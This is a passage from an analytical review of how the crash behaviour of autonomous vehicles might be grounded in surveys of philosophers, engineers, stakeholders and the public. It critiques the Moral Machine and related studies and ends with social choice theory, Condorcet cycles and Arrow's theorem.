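Pflanzer and colleagues also tested whether a philosopher's moral theory affected these weights. The participants had said how much they cared about 11 considerations, such as people's motives, their duties, and the happiness or suffering they cause. An algorithm grouped the participants into three clusters by the similarity of their answers, and the researchers labelled these virtue ethicists (159 people, 58 percent), utilitarians (78 people, 28.5 percent) and deontologists (37 people, 13.5 percent). The researchers expected deontologists to put more weight on the rules, utilitarians on the outcome and virtue ethicists on the driver's character, but they found no statistically significant difference of this kind.

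They take this as a sign that philosophers with competing theories may share a "potential universal core" of moral intuitions about traffic, which would make it easier to write widely acceptable guidelines for autonomous vehicles. If so, much of the disagreement in the philosophical literature would matter less to designers than it seems to. But the study doesn't strongly support the idea of a shared core.

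One problem is that there were only 37 deontologists, fewer than five for each of the eight versions of a story. For the whole sample, the standard error on the effect of rule-following was 0.27 points. If deontologists' ratings vary as much as everyone else's, the standard error for a group of 37 would be about 0.74 points, so their true effect could easily be 1.5 points higher or lower than the estimate, which is more than half of the effect of rule-following. A study of this size might not detect a difference even if deontologists cared a good deal more about rules than utilitarians do.

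It's also doubtful that the clusters correspond to moral theories. The reliability of the theory questionnaire, which measures how closely answers to its items correlate, was 0.635, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. The average scores also fit the labels poorly. The "virtue ethicists" cared more about duties and rules than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), and more about happiness and suffering than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53). The largest cluster may consist of people who agree with most statements. In the PhilPapers Survey, where philosophers chose their own labels, far fewer than 58 percent chose virtue ethics. If the labels don't separate people by theory, that could explain why they failed to predict anything.

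The result also rests on one story. The details of the school-run story explained about half of the variation in its ratings, but those of the cat story explained only about 8 percent, so Pflanzer and colleagues repeated their tests without the cat story. That left one rating from each philosopher. The researchers also tried to estimate how each philosopher weighed the three ingredients, but even two ratings per person are too few to estimate three separate weights.

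A much larger study of these stories still wouldn't settle much, because the main theories mostly agree about them. None of them supports being abusive, running a light or having an accident. The theories conflict when following a rule makes the outcome worse, as it may for the car stuck behind a cyclist at the double yellow lines. People who agree about a yellow light could therefore still disagree completely about the wall and the café.

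The finding about rules is more useful. The philosophers marked drivers down for breaking a rule even when the stakes were low and the outcome was good, and a driverless car that bends the rules could well get the same reaction. The finding about character is harder to apply. Averaged over outcomes, a caring driver who obeyed the rules scored 7.8, but an abusive driver who did the same scored 4.7, about as low as a caring driver who broke them. A car has no such character. Perhaps people would judge the manufacturer's character instead, but every driver in the stories was human, as Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge. They add that telling people how a journey ended allows luck to influence their ratings, whereas software has to choose before the outcome is known.

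### What engineers say when the case changes

A group led by Stephen Milford at the University of Basel interviewed 46 people between March 2022 and July 2023. Of these, 33 had direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles, ten worked in related fields such as traffic management, and three were regulators. Several papers draw on the project, so their results are not independent.

In the interviews for *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025), each expert considered two crash dilemmas. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car. The car must either hit the boulder, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. After the expert answered, the interviewer tried to change their mind by altering details such as the number of people on each side, whether one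 of them was pregnant, or whether a pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road.

Eight of the experts changed their answer in both cases and 13 changed it in neither. Six changed it only for the two pedestrians, and two only for the boulder. Another 11 wavered without committing to a new view. The last six avoided the question even when the interviewer pressed them. One of these proposed tossing a coin and said the technology should stop if cars had to do so more than very rarely. Another objected that a real car would have more than two options.

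The experts who changed their answers weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Someone who would hit the pedestrian on the left, but changes her mind when she learns that ten people are standing there, may have applied the same principle both times. By contrast, the philosophers who showed order effects changed their answers even though nothing relevant about the case had changed. The interviews show which details the experts thought were relevant, but not whether an expert would answer the same question the same way twice.

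The most common reason was the number of lives, which 17 experts cited. Not all of them were strict utilitarians. One thought that killing one person to save a busload would make sense at some point, but set the bar "pretty high" and was reluctant to do it to save only a few. Some argued on practical grounds that a car should steer away from a group because a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's.

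Ten experts appealed to the rules of the road. One said a car should never mount the pavement, even to save several passengers, because the pedestrian there "has nothing to do with it". Another rejected the idea that a pedestrian could be on the wrong side of the road, and described jaywalking as a concept that takes public space away from people.

Ten also appealed to responsibility, but it counted against different people in the two cases. On the blind bend it was the pedestrian, who was standing where he shouldn't be, and with the boulder it was the occupant, who had chosen to travel by car and accept the risk. Eight experts kept to that second judgement whatever the interviewer changed, and one applied it to children because their parents had put them in the car. A committee might therefore agree unanimously that responsibility matters and still be unable to tell a programmer what the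 car should do.

Five experts wanted to consider how good or valuable the people involved were, a worrying view among those who build or regulate the cars. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant in every case.

These counts don't show which principles matter most to the experts. Each interviewer improvised, so one expert might have heard about a bus full of children and another about a jaywalker. An expert who never mentioned the number of people at risk may still care about it. Nearly everyone also heard the pedestrian case before the boulder case. Milford and colleagues recognise that this order could have affected the answers, which would fit what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found.

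Many of the engineers doubted that their own morals should guide the software. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) reports on the 24 experts based in Switzerland. Asked whether their personal moral framework would be a suitable guide for programming how a car acts in a collision, eight said no, four were unsure and two said yes. One of those who said no said he was "just one person", and another expected to be biased. A third described himself as ambitious, aggressive and fond of risk, and thought his approach might not be the most conservative one. Only one of the 24 seemed to have worked out a moral framework by deliberate reflection, and 11 traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing.

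Seventeen of the 24 experts wanted an ethical framework from outside, and 14 thought a wide mix of people should help write it. Their modesty is welcome, but engineers will still have to choose the planner's weights if no framework sets them. One expert said he would refuse to program a car for a dilemma without clear guidelines, but, as Hübner and White observed, the car would still react somehow.

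The wish for a framework may also come partly from a wish to avoid blame. Half of the 24 accepted that programmers bear some moral responsibility, and one remarked that programmers don't necessarily want that responsibility and would be happy to follow a guideline. Engineers might therefore welcome almost any official rule, so their support for having one shouldn't count as evidence that a particular rule is fair.

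The full group of 46 also discussed how a machine's decision to kill differs from a person's. As Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) report in *'That's just weird'*, 16 of them said that a fatal decision really originates outside the vehicle, and several named the car's designers or programmers. Some disliked the resulting uniformity. One pointed out that human drivers in the same emergency would each do something different, while every car running the same algorithm would do the same thing, and he felt that something would be lost. Another saw an advantage, because programming the cars would force society to spell out its principles.

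The objection is right that aggregation has a real drawback. If 60 percent of drivers would brake and 40 percent would swerve, human traffic contains some of each. A fleet that follows the majority brakes every time, so the minority's view has no effect, and the people whom braking puts at risk are at risk in every such crash. The variety among human drivers is not very fair either, since a pedestrian's chances depend on who happens to be driving, and nobody chose or agreed to that.

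### How a panel comes to agree

Milford's interviewers spoke to the experts separately and left their disagreements unresolved. The Delphi method, by contrast, is meant to bring experts closer to agreement. Each expert fills in a questionnaire, usually anonymously. An organiser sends back a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again after reading it. This continues until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are finished. Anonymity is supposed to stop the most senior or talkative person from dominating.

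Feedback can improve answers by spreading information. If one panel member knows the injury statistics and explains them, the others have a good reason to change their scores. But feedback can also produce agreement without anyone learning anything. Suppose five experts rate a harm at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. They see that the average is 5, and each moves halfway towards it to avoid being an outlier. The new scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is the same and the spread has halved, so a report could truthfully say that the panel had moved towards consensus, even though the experts who gave 1 and 9 may have had the best reasons for their scores.

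To tell the two apart, an organiser can ask panellists why they changed their scores, give half the panel no feedback and see whether that half's scores still converge, and publish the first-round scores alongside the final ones.

Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, combined Delphi surveys with a workshop in North Carolina. The 19 panellists were researchers in fields including transport engineering, computer science, philosophy and public policy. They considered 21 impacts of road vehicles, made up of 13 harms, such as deaths and lost driving jobs, and eight benefits. They scored these impacts under four policies:

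1. The present system, with no autonomous vehicles.
2. Autonomous vehicles with no regulation.
3. Regulated autonomous vehicles that private individuals can own.
4. Regulated autonomous vehicles that only commercial fleets can own.

The panellists also weighted each impact by importance, and the researchers used these weights to calculate total harms and benefits. Regulated fleets scored best, slightly ahead of regulated private cars and clearly ahead of unregulated ones. The present system had the greatest harms.

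The panel scored the harms on a four-point scale, saw the results, and then scored them again on a ten-point scale. The panellists' total harm scores for the unregulated policy varied about as much as those for the other policies in the first round, but varied more in the second. Dubljevic and colleagues suggest that the feedback may be responsible. Discussion may have made some panellists more alarmed about unregulated cars and left others unmoved. But because the scale changed when the panel got its feedback, nobody can separate the two effects.

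Other features of the study probably did more to favour the winning policy. Two of the eight benefits were "ensuring oversight and accountability" and "recognizing appropriate governmental and policy roles". A regulated policy will score well on these almost by definition, and oversight was one of its two largest benefits. The researchers treated the present system as the baseline, so it couldn't score on any benefit, but they still counted its harms. The lead author drafted the list of impacts, and five of his co-authors helped revise it before the full panel saw it. Of the 19 panellists, 15 were among the paper's authors.

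The conclusion could still be right, because inspecting vehicles and limiting where they can drive may well prevent harm. But the study is weak evidence that independent experts would reach the same conclusion, since the people giving the scores had also helped decide what to score. The panel also included no truck or taxi drivers, though losing their jobs was one of the 13 harms. Dubljevic and colleagues concede that a group like theirs is far from representative of society, but say policymakers should still pay attention to it.

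### What users, operators, makers and legislators want

Stakeholder surveys are meant to avoid the problem of the narrow panel by including several interested groups. For *A New Decomposed Fuzzy-Best-Worst-Analytic Hierarchy Process Model to Evaluate Perspectives*, Duleba, Kutlu Gündoğdu and Esztergár-Kiss (2025) surveyed four groups about shared autonomous cars that people would use without other passengers. Respondents compared aims in pairs and said how much more important one was than the other. The researchers turned these comparisons into weights that add up to 1 within each group. They then multiplied each weight by the group's importance, which they had calculated from a separate set of comparisons.

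| Group | Respondents kept | Number of aims | Top aim and its weight | Importance of group | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 24 of 37 | 6 | Shorter travel time, 0.214 | 0.284 | 0.061 |
| Legislators | 7 of 8 | 8 | Higher GDP, 0.162 | 0.268 | 0.043 |
| Operators | 8 of 8 | 3 | More revenue, 0.373 | 0.232 | 0.087 |
| Manufacturers | 8 of 8 | 3 | Travellers' trust, 0.343 | 0.216 | 0.074 |

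The groups want different things. Duleba and colleagues conclude that increasing revenue is the most important aim for the stakeholders as a whole. They advise policymakers to prioritize it and another of the operators' aims, linking the cars with other kinds of transport.

That conclusion depends heavily on the number of aims on each list. Operators divided their total weight among three aims, and users divided theirs among six. If every aim in a group had equal weight, each operator aim would have a combined score of 0.077 and each user aim only 0.047, even though users are the more important group. An operator aim with only an even share would therefore score higher than the users' top aim. The results look different when each weight is compared with an even share within its own group. Legislators gave GDP 1.30 times an even share and users gave travel time 1.28 times, while operators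 gave revenue only 1.12 times. Duleba and colleagues mention that lists should be roughly equal in length, but they don't think moderate differences bias the scores.

The tilt doesn't determine the result of every survey. Hamadneh, Duleba and Esztergar-Kiss (2022), in *Stakeholder viewpoints analysis of the autonomous vehicle industry*, used the same groups and aims with an older scoring method, and travel safety, which is on the users' list, came first. Duleba and colleagues think their newer result is more realistic because it is more "incentive-driven". It may better predict how companies will behave, but that doesn't make it a better guide to what policymakers should pursue. Passengers and pedestrians have no obvious reason to adopt operators' interest in revenue as their own goal.

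The way criteria are grouped under aims also affects the rankings within a single group of respondents. Users' top aim was a shorter travel time, but when the researchers broke each aim down into more specific criteria, the users' top criterion was a reduction in accidents caused by ordinary cars. The weight given to travel time was divided among four criteria, and the weight given to safety between only two. The answers of the same 24 users could therefore be cited to show that users care most about travel time or that they care most about safety.

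The researchers excluded 13 of the original 37 users because their comparisons were too inconsistent, as when someone prefers comfort to speed, speed to price, and price to comfort. This standard check removes careless answers, but it may also remove people who are torn between two aims. Almost all of those excluded were ordinary users. All the operators and manufacturers passed, possibly because their list of three aims left less room for contradiction.

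A newer survey of stakeholders in the European Union, *Ranking the criteria for autonomous vehicle adoption from different stakeholders' viewpoints* (Çelikbilek, Duleba and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. Safety was the most important consideration in every group. Users also wanted lower fuel consumption and less time in the car, but hardly cared about cheaper insurance.

Agreement that safety comes first does not settle how risk should be distributed. The three cars that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated were all designed to reduce risk, but they differed in whose risk counted. For legislators in the newer survey, the most influential criterion was "increased vehicle and passenger safety", which does not mention pedestrians.

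## Surveys of the public: real differences and differences made by the question

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in June 2016, had to choose who should die in a crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million of these choices, from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Other researchers later built a voting system on these choices, so it matters what the data can show.

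### How the Moral Machine turned clicks into preferences

In every scenario, a driverless car's brakes have failed. The visitor sees pictures of what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each outcome kills one group of characters and spares the other. Each group has one to five members, and the 20 possible characters include a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a female executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

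A session has 13 scenarios, one of which is entirely random. The website builds the other 12 by making two scenarios for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, high status against low, fit against unfit, and women against men. In all 12 it also randomises whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors produce about 26 million possible scenarios.

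Awad and colleagues measured each factor with an "average marginal component effect". This is the probability that respondents spare characters with one attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age, the effect is 0.49. A scenario about age always sets a younger group against an older one, and the respondent spares exactly one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time.

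*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column gives them as shares of choices, converted in the same way.

| Preference | Effect | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| High status over low | 0.35 | 68% |
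| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The order of the public's priorities in this table partly depends on which groups the researchers paired. In the scenarios behind these figures, young characters never faced other young characters, and women never faced other women. The researchers later added a few scenarios with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such scenarios equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the other three. Age would fall to about 0.25 and species to 0.29, so crossing legally would outrank both. They argue that this would make comparisons between the nine factors unfair. Their choice is reasonable,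 but a designer who saw only the final table wouldn't know about it.

The sample is also self-selected. About 70 percent of the participants were men, and most had been to college. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which reuses the data, adds that most respondents to the optional demographic survey were under 30. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. Most of the effects barely changed. The exception was the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which is awkward because a real car could act on that factor most easily, since it can detect whether someone is inside it but not whether someone is an executive. Reweighting also assumes that a young woman who never visited the website would answer like one who did.

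### What an average effect hides

Suppose respondents spare the young in 75 percent of choices. Everyone might do so three times out of four, or three quarters of people might always do so while the rest always spare the old. Or half might always spare the young while the other half ignore age, and so spare the young half the time. The average effect is 0.50 in all three cases, but a designer might reasonably treat them differently, because a quarter of the population firmly opposes sparing the young in the second case and nobody does in the third.

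Each complete session included two scenarios about age, so the raw data contain some evidence about which public is the real one. These invented populations would produce different pairs of answers:

| Population | Young spared twice | One of each | Old spared twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young 75% of the time | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 75% always spare the young, 25% always the old | 75% | 0% | 25% |
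| 50% always spare the young, 50% ignore age | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The comparison would be rough, because the two scenarios also differ in other ways, such as who is crossing legally. But it would be more informative than the average, which doesn't show how people's choices were distributed.

An average effect can even favour the option that most people lean against. Suppose 40 people out of 100 always spare an executive over a homeless person, while the other 60 spare the executive 45 percent of the time. Together they spare the executive in 67 percent of choices and the homeless person in 33 percent, an effect of 0.34. Awad and colleagues found almost exactly this effect for status, but in this example most people lean towards the homeless person. Averaging gives more influence to people who apply a factor rigidly, and whether it should is a question about fairness.

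Awad and colleagues compared respondents by sex, age, religiosity, income, education and politics. On each of the nine preferences, the groups they compared leaned the same way. This eases the worry about conflict between those groups, but people of the same age, sex and religion can still disagree with each other.

### Three clusters of countries

The best-known finding about disagreement concerns countries. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects for each. They rescaled each effect to show how far a country was from the average, relative to the spread among countries. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar countries into larger groups, which produced three main clusters:

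- A **Western** cluster, with North America and much of Europe.
- An **Eastern** cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A **Southern** cluster, with much of Latin America, and France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences between pedestrians and passengers, or between people crossing legally and people crossing illegally.

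These differences are in the strength of preferences, and the rescaling makes them look larger than they are. Before rescaling, the effect of age ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across countries, which means people spared the younger group in about 70 percent of choices in the countries with the weakest preference and about 80 percent in those with the strongest. A designer who wanted one rule about age and had only these figures would get the same answer from a majority vote almost everywhere.

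The clusters also match cultural regions only partly. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups and compared them with nine established cultural regions, about 59 percent of countries belonged to the region most common in their group. That is far better than chance, so the pattern is probably real, but some countries were grouped unexpectedly, such as Brazil with Poland and Russia. A carmaker that assigned settings by cluster would get some countries wrong, and would also overrule people who disagree with the majority in their own country.

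Some differences between countries may reflect road conditions more than people's values. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues attribute this to experience of rules that are often broken and rarely enforced. If a road has no usable crossing for a mile, walking across it isn't especially reckless. Two people could therefore agree that reckless pedestrians should bear more of the risk and still answer differently because they are picturing different streets.

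### Approving of a car and declining to buy it

Visitors to the Moral Machine made their choices as spectators. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) also asked people what they would want to ride in. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 US residents, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and paid 25 cents each.

In one survey, 76 percent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian. Many respondents still approved when they imagined themselves in the car with a family member. However, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

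Another survey separated the questions more cleanly by asking respondents to divide 100 points among several algorithms according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of purchase.

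These answers don't contradict each other, even when the same person gives both, because the questions are about different things. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts a version of the family scenario to language models. One question is about the "more moral course of action" when 20 pedestrians appear on a bridge, while a later one begins by asking the respondent to imagine being "in the market to purchase" a car. Someone can sincerely think that a policy is best for everyone and also prefer an exception for her own family. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people who would all like others to ride in harm-minimising cars may each choose one that protects its own passengers.

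Most respondents did not support a rule requiring cars to minimise harm, which is a problem for the social dilemma explanation. The usual solution to a social dilemma is a rule that binds everybody, so respondents who believed that everyone would be better off in harm-minimising cars, and only feared being the one who gave way, would have had a reason to support it. Even in the scenario most favourable to regulation, where the respondent was alone in the car and ten pedestrians were at risk, average support was below the midpoint of the scale (95 percent confidence interval 36 to 48). The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties, and 59 if it didn't.

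One explanation is that "more moral" can mean admirable as well as required. Many people admire a stranger who runs into a burning house but wouldn't want a law that forced him to. A designer who counted the 76 percent as votes for a mandatory policy would be attributing to respondents a view that many of them rejected when asked directly. Respondents may also distrust the government or dislike thinking about a car that would kill them.

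Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars. But they collected the answers in 2015, from people who had almost certainly never ridden in a driverless car, and they caution that the gap in purchase intentions may not last. Answers to a purchase question are also harder to interpret when passengers hail a driverless taxi, since they don't choose its software.

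### Giving people the option of equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had made people appear to prefer unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain direct questions about policy. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

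The table shows their results beside the Moral Machine's. The last row is from another of their surveys, of 843 Americans, in which the third option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.

| | More lives over fewer | Young over old | Women over men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, share of choices | 76% | 75% | 56% |
| Direct question with two options | 99.6% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
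| Chose equal treatment, first wording | 39.7% | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Chose equal treatment, second wording | 17.9% | 61.1% | 92.6% |

Bigman and Gray's two-option results match the Moral Machine's in direction but not in size, although they describe the match as close. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women in 56 percent of choices, while almost 88 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents favoured women when they had to pick a policy. The samples differ, but the question format probably matters too. Someone who slightly prefers to spare women will often be swayed by other features of a crash, such as the number of victims, but that slight preference is enough to decide their answer when gender is the only feature in the question.

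In their reply, published with the critique, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording because the two unequal options mentioned killing and the equal one didn't. They suggested an equally accurate description would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The change between the last two rows supports them to some extent, although the samples also changed. The equal-treatment answers in the first row are strange in any case, because almost 40 percent of respondents wanted equal treatment for a larger and a smaller group, and it is hard to know what they thought a car would then do.

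The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after 13 scenarios, one for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and legal crossing remained strong. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common position was equal treatment. Slider settings clearly conflicted with scenario choices only on status. People had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios, but set the slider to equal treatment when asked openly.

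The slider data are weaker evidence about age than they appear. The website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not want to contradict choices they have just made. Someone who had spared several children would find the slider already near the children's end and would have to drag it back to the middle.

Paulo and colleagues add that respondents may have taken "equally" to mean ignoring personal features, as Bigman and Gray seem to have intended, or choosing at random. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee (2025) removes this ambiguity by including random selection as an explicit option in a survey of Australian adults. He presented six dilemmas and explained the legal position in each. In one, a pallet falls off a truck ahead. The car can hit the pallet and kill its own passenger, swerve into a motorcyclist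 without a helmet and kill him, or swerve into a rider in full protective gear, who would be badly injured but survive.

Rafiee summarises his respondents' priorities with labels such as "injury over sacrifice" and "harm confinement and lawfulness". The first presumably favours hitting the rider in full gear, which would harm the person who took the most care. The legal explanations make the questions more realistic but may steer the answers. In another dilemma, for example, respondents learn that five pedestrians are legally at fault before deciding whether the car should hit them or a cyclist. Rafiee also left out age and other personal features because he considers it wrong to discriminate on them. His survey can help a designer who already shares this view, but it can't show whether Australians do.

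The surveys with an equality option give designers good grounds for leaving gender, fitness and status out of the software, and for saving more people when everything else is equal. Age is still disputed. Most people spare the child when they have to choose, but many of them might prefer a car that ignored age, and there is no obviously neutral way to ask them.

### Small risks instead of certain deaths

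All these scenarios specify who will die. Real cars mostly distribute small risks, and people may judge those differently. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked whether a car should minimise the probability of an accident or balance that probability against the accident's severity. Krügel reports that respondents cared about both probability and severity in his dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), which summarises this and related work.

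In one survey from this research, 1,807 people in Germany saw a driverless car travelling between two other vehicles and could move it left or right. A collision was very unlikely in any position, and least likely in the middle, but it would kill everyone involved. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the car carries one passenger, the vehicle on the left carries five people and the vehicle on the right carries one. In the middle, the chance of hitting each vehicle is one in a million. Moving right might lower the chance on the left to 0.7 in a million and raise the chance on the right to 1.5 in a million. The total chance of a crash would then rise from 2.0 to 2.2 in a million, while the expected number of deaths would fall from 8 to 7.2 per million such situations.

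On average, respondents moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. They moved it about as far when they imagined themselves as the passenger, although this raised their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 percent correctly said that the middle was the safest place for the car, so few of them can have moved it by mistake.

The comparison with Bonnefon and colleagues can't show whether people are less selfish about small risks than about certain death, because the studies differed in both the risk and the decision. The German respondents decided where the car should drive, while the reluctant Americans decided which car to buy. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked only about morality, their respondents also approved of sacrificing themselves. It is still plausible that risk matters, since many people would accept a slight danger to help a stranger but wouldn't give up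 their lives. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which of two cars they would buy, one that always takes the safest position for its passenger or one that moves over for a full minibus.

There is also less sign of a cultural divide when people are asked about risk. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This is compatible with the Moral Machine's clusters, which differ most on age, status, gender, fitness and pets. Designers don't need such details about a bus's passengers to decide how much room a car should leave beside it.

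These surveys come closest to the decisions that planning software makes, but they don't supply a weight for the planner to use. The positions are averages across people, and each German respondent saw only one traffic situation, so the results don't show how any individual would trade one risk for another. Surveys that ask people to rank their priorities, such as the 2026 European one by Çelikbilek and colleagues, are even less helpful, because ranking safety first doesn't show how much extra risk passengers would accept to make a cyclist safer.

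People may find it easier to agree on requirements that don't set one road user against another. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her several metres. Krügel notes that many autonomous vehicles still can't reliably detect that they have been in an accident. His respondents strongly wanted cars to detect collisions and behave appropriately afterwards, and said they would pay for the technology.

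### Asking the same person again

Everything so far assumes that a respondent would give the same answer next week. The Moral Machine data can't show whether this is true, because with 26 million scenarios almost nobody saw the same one twice. Awad and colleagues found that the average effects were similar whether a scenario came first or thirteenth in a session. But averages can stay the same while individuals change their minds, if about as many switch in one direction as in the other.

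The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), based on interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, likewise found that participants could change their opinions and sometimes lacked confidence in them.

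Choices about cars could be more stable than choices about kidney allocation, because nearly everyone has used a road and kidney allocation is unfamiliar to most people. But they could also be less stable, because a respondent may think like a driver one day and a pedestrian the next, while the kidney questions had no passenger to identify with.

If crash judgements are about equally unstable, how much that matters depends on how a designer uses them. Suppose that 60 percent of people would settle on braking and 40 percent on swerving, but each person gives the opposite answer 15 percent of the time. A survey would then find about 57 percent in favour of braking, a smaller majority that a large sample would still detect reliably. But a car that set its policy from its owner's single answer would be wrong about 15 percent of owners.

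This calculation assumes that everyone has a settled view behind their noisy answers. The link with difficulty suggests that some people don't, and asking them more often would only measure more precisely how torn they are. The Moral Machine team acknowledge a similar possibility in their reply to Bigman and Gray, that different survey methods may bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". A survey could record this indecision by repeating a few questions and letting people answer that they are unsure. Someone who chose to brake one time and swerve another could then be counted as undecided, instead of as a vote for one or the other.

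## Rules for combining conflicting rankings and scores

Even if every survey respondent has a settled ranking of the options and reports it accurately, someone still has to combine the rankings. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of procedures for doing this and of which conditions those procedures can meet together. Its results matter to designers because they show how a collective answer can depend more on the procedure than on the respondents' rankings.

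### Majorities that go round in a circle

A driverless car can't stop in time for several people in the road. It can brake in its lane, swerve into a wall, or swerve onto a pavement where someone is walking. Three equally large groups of citizens rank these options as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keepers | Brake | Wall | Pavement |
| Life-counters | Wall | Pavement | Brake |
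| Passenger-protectors | Pavement | Brake | Wall |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. Lane-keepers dislike swerving, especially toward a bystander. Life-counters think braking would kill the most people, and they would rather endanger the passenger than the bystander. Passenger-protectors want to spare the people in the road, but not by driving the passenger into a wall.

If the citizens vote on two options at a time, braking beats the wall by two to one, because lane-keepers and passenger-protectors both prefer it. The wall beats the pavement by the same margin, and so does the pavement against braking. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whatever the car does, two thirds of the citizens would prefer a particular alternative.

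A committee could try to escape the cycle by voting between two options and then between the winner and the third. If it starts with braking against the wall, braking wins and then loses to the pavement. If it starts with the wall against the pavement, the wall wins and then loses to braking. If it starts with the pavement against braking, the pavement wins and then loses to the wall. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore choose the result by setting the order of the votes, even though the outcome would look like a collective decision.

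### Arrow's theorem and what a designer could give up

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he thought a procedure for combining rankings should meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
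3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always become the collective ones.

Arrow's theorem states that, with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took this as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. A designer can draw the milder conclusion that she has to decide which conditions to give up. Few designers would want to override a unanimous preference or appoint a dictator, so the realistic candidates are the other three.

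A designer can give up unrestricted domain when she knows that people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite option and likes other options less the further they are from it. Members of a panel deciding how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist might have such preferences about distance. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins. If five members want 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5 metres, then 1.5 metres beats every other distance.

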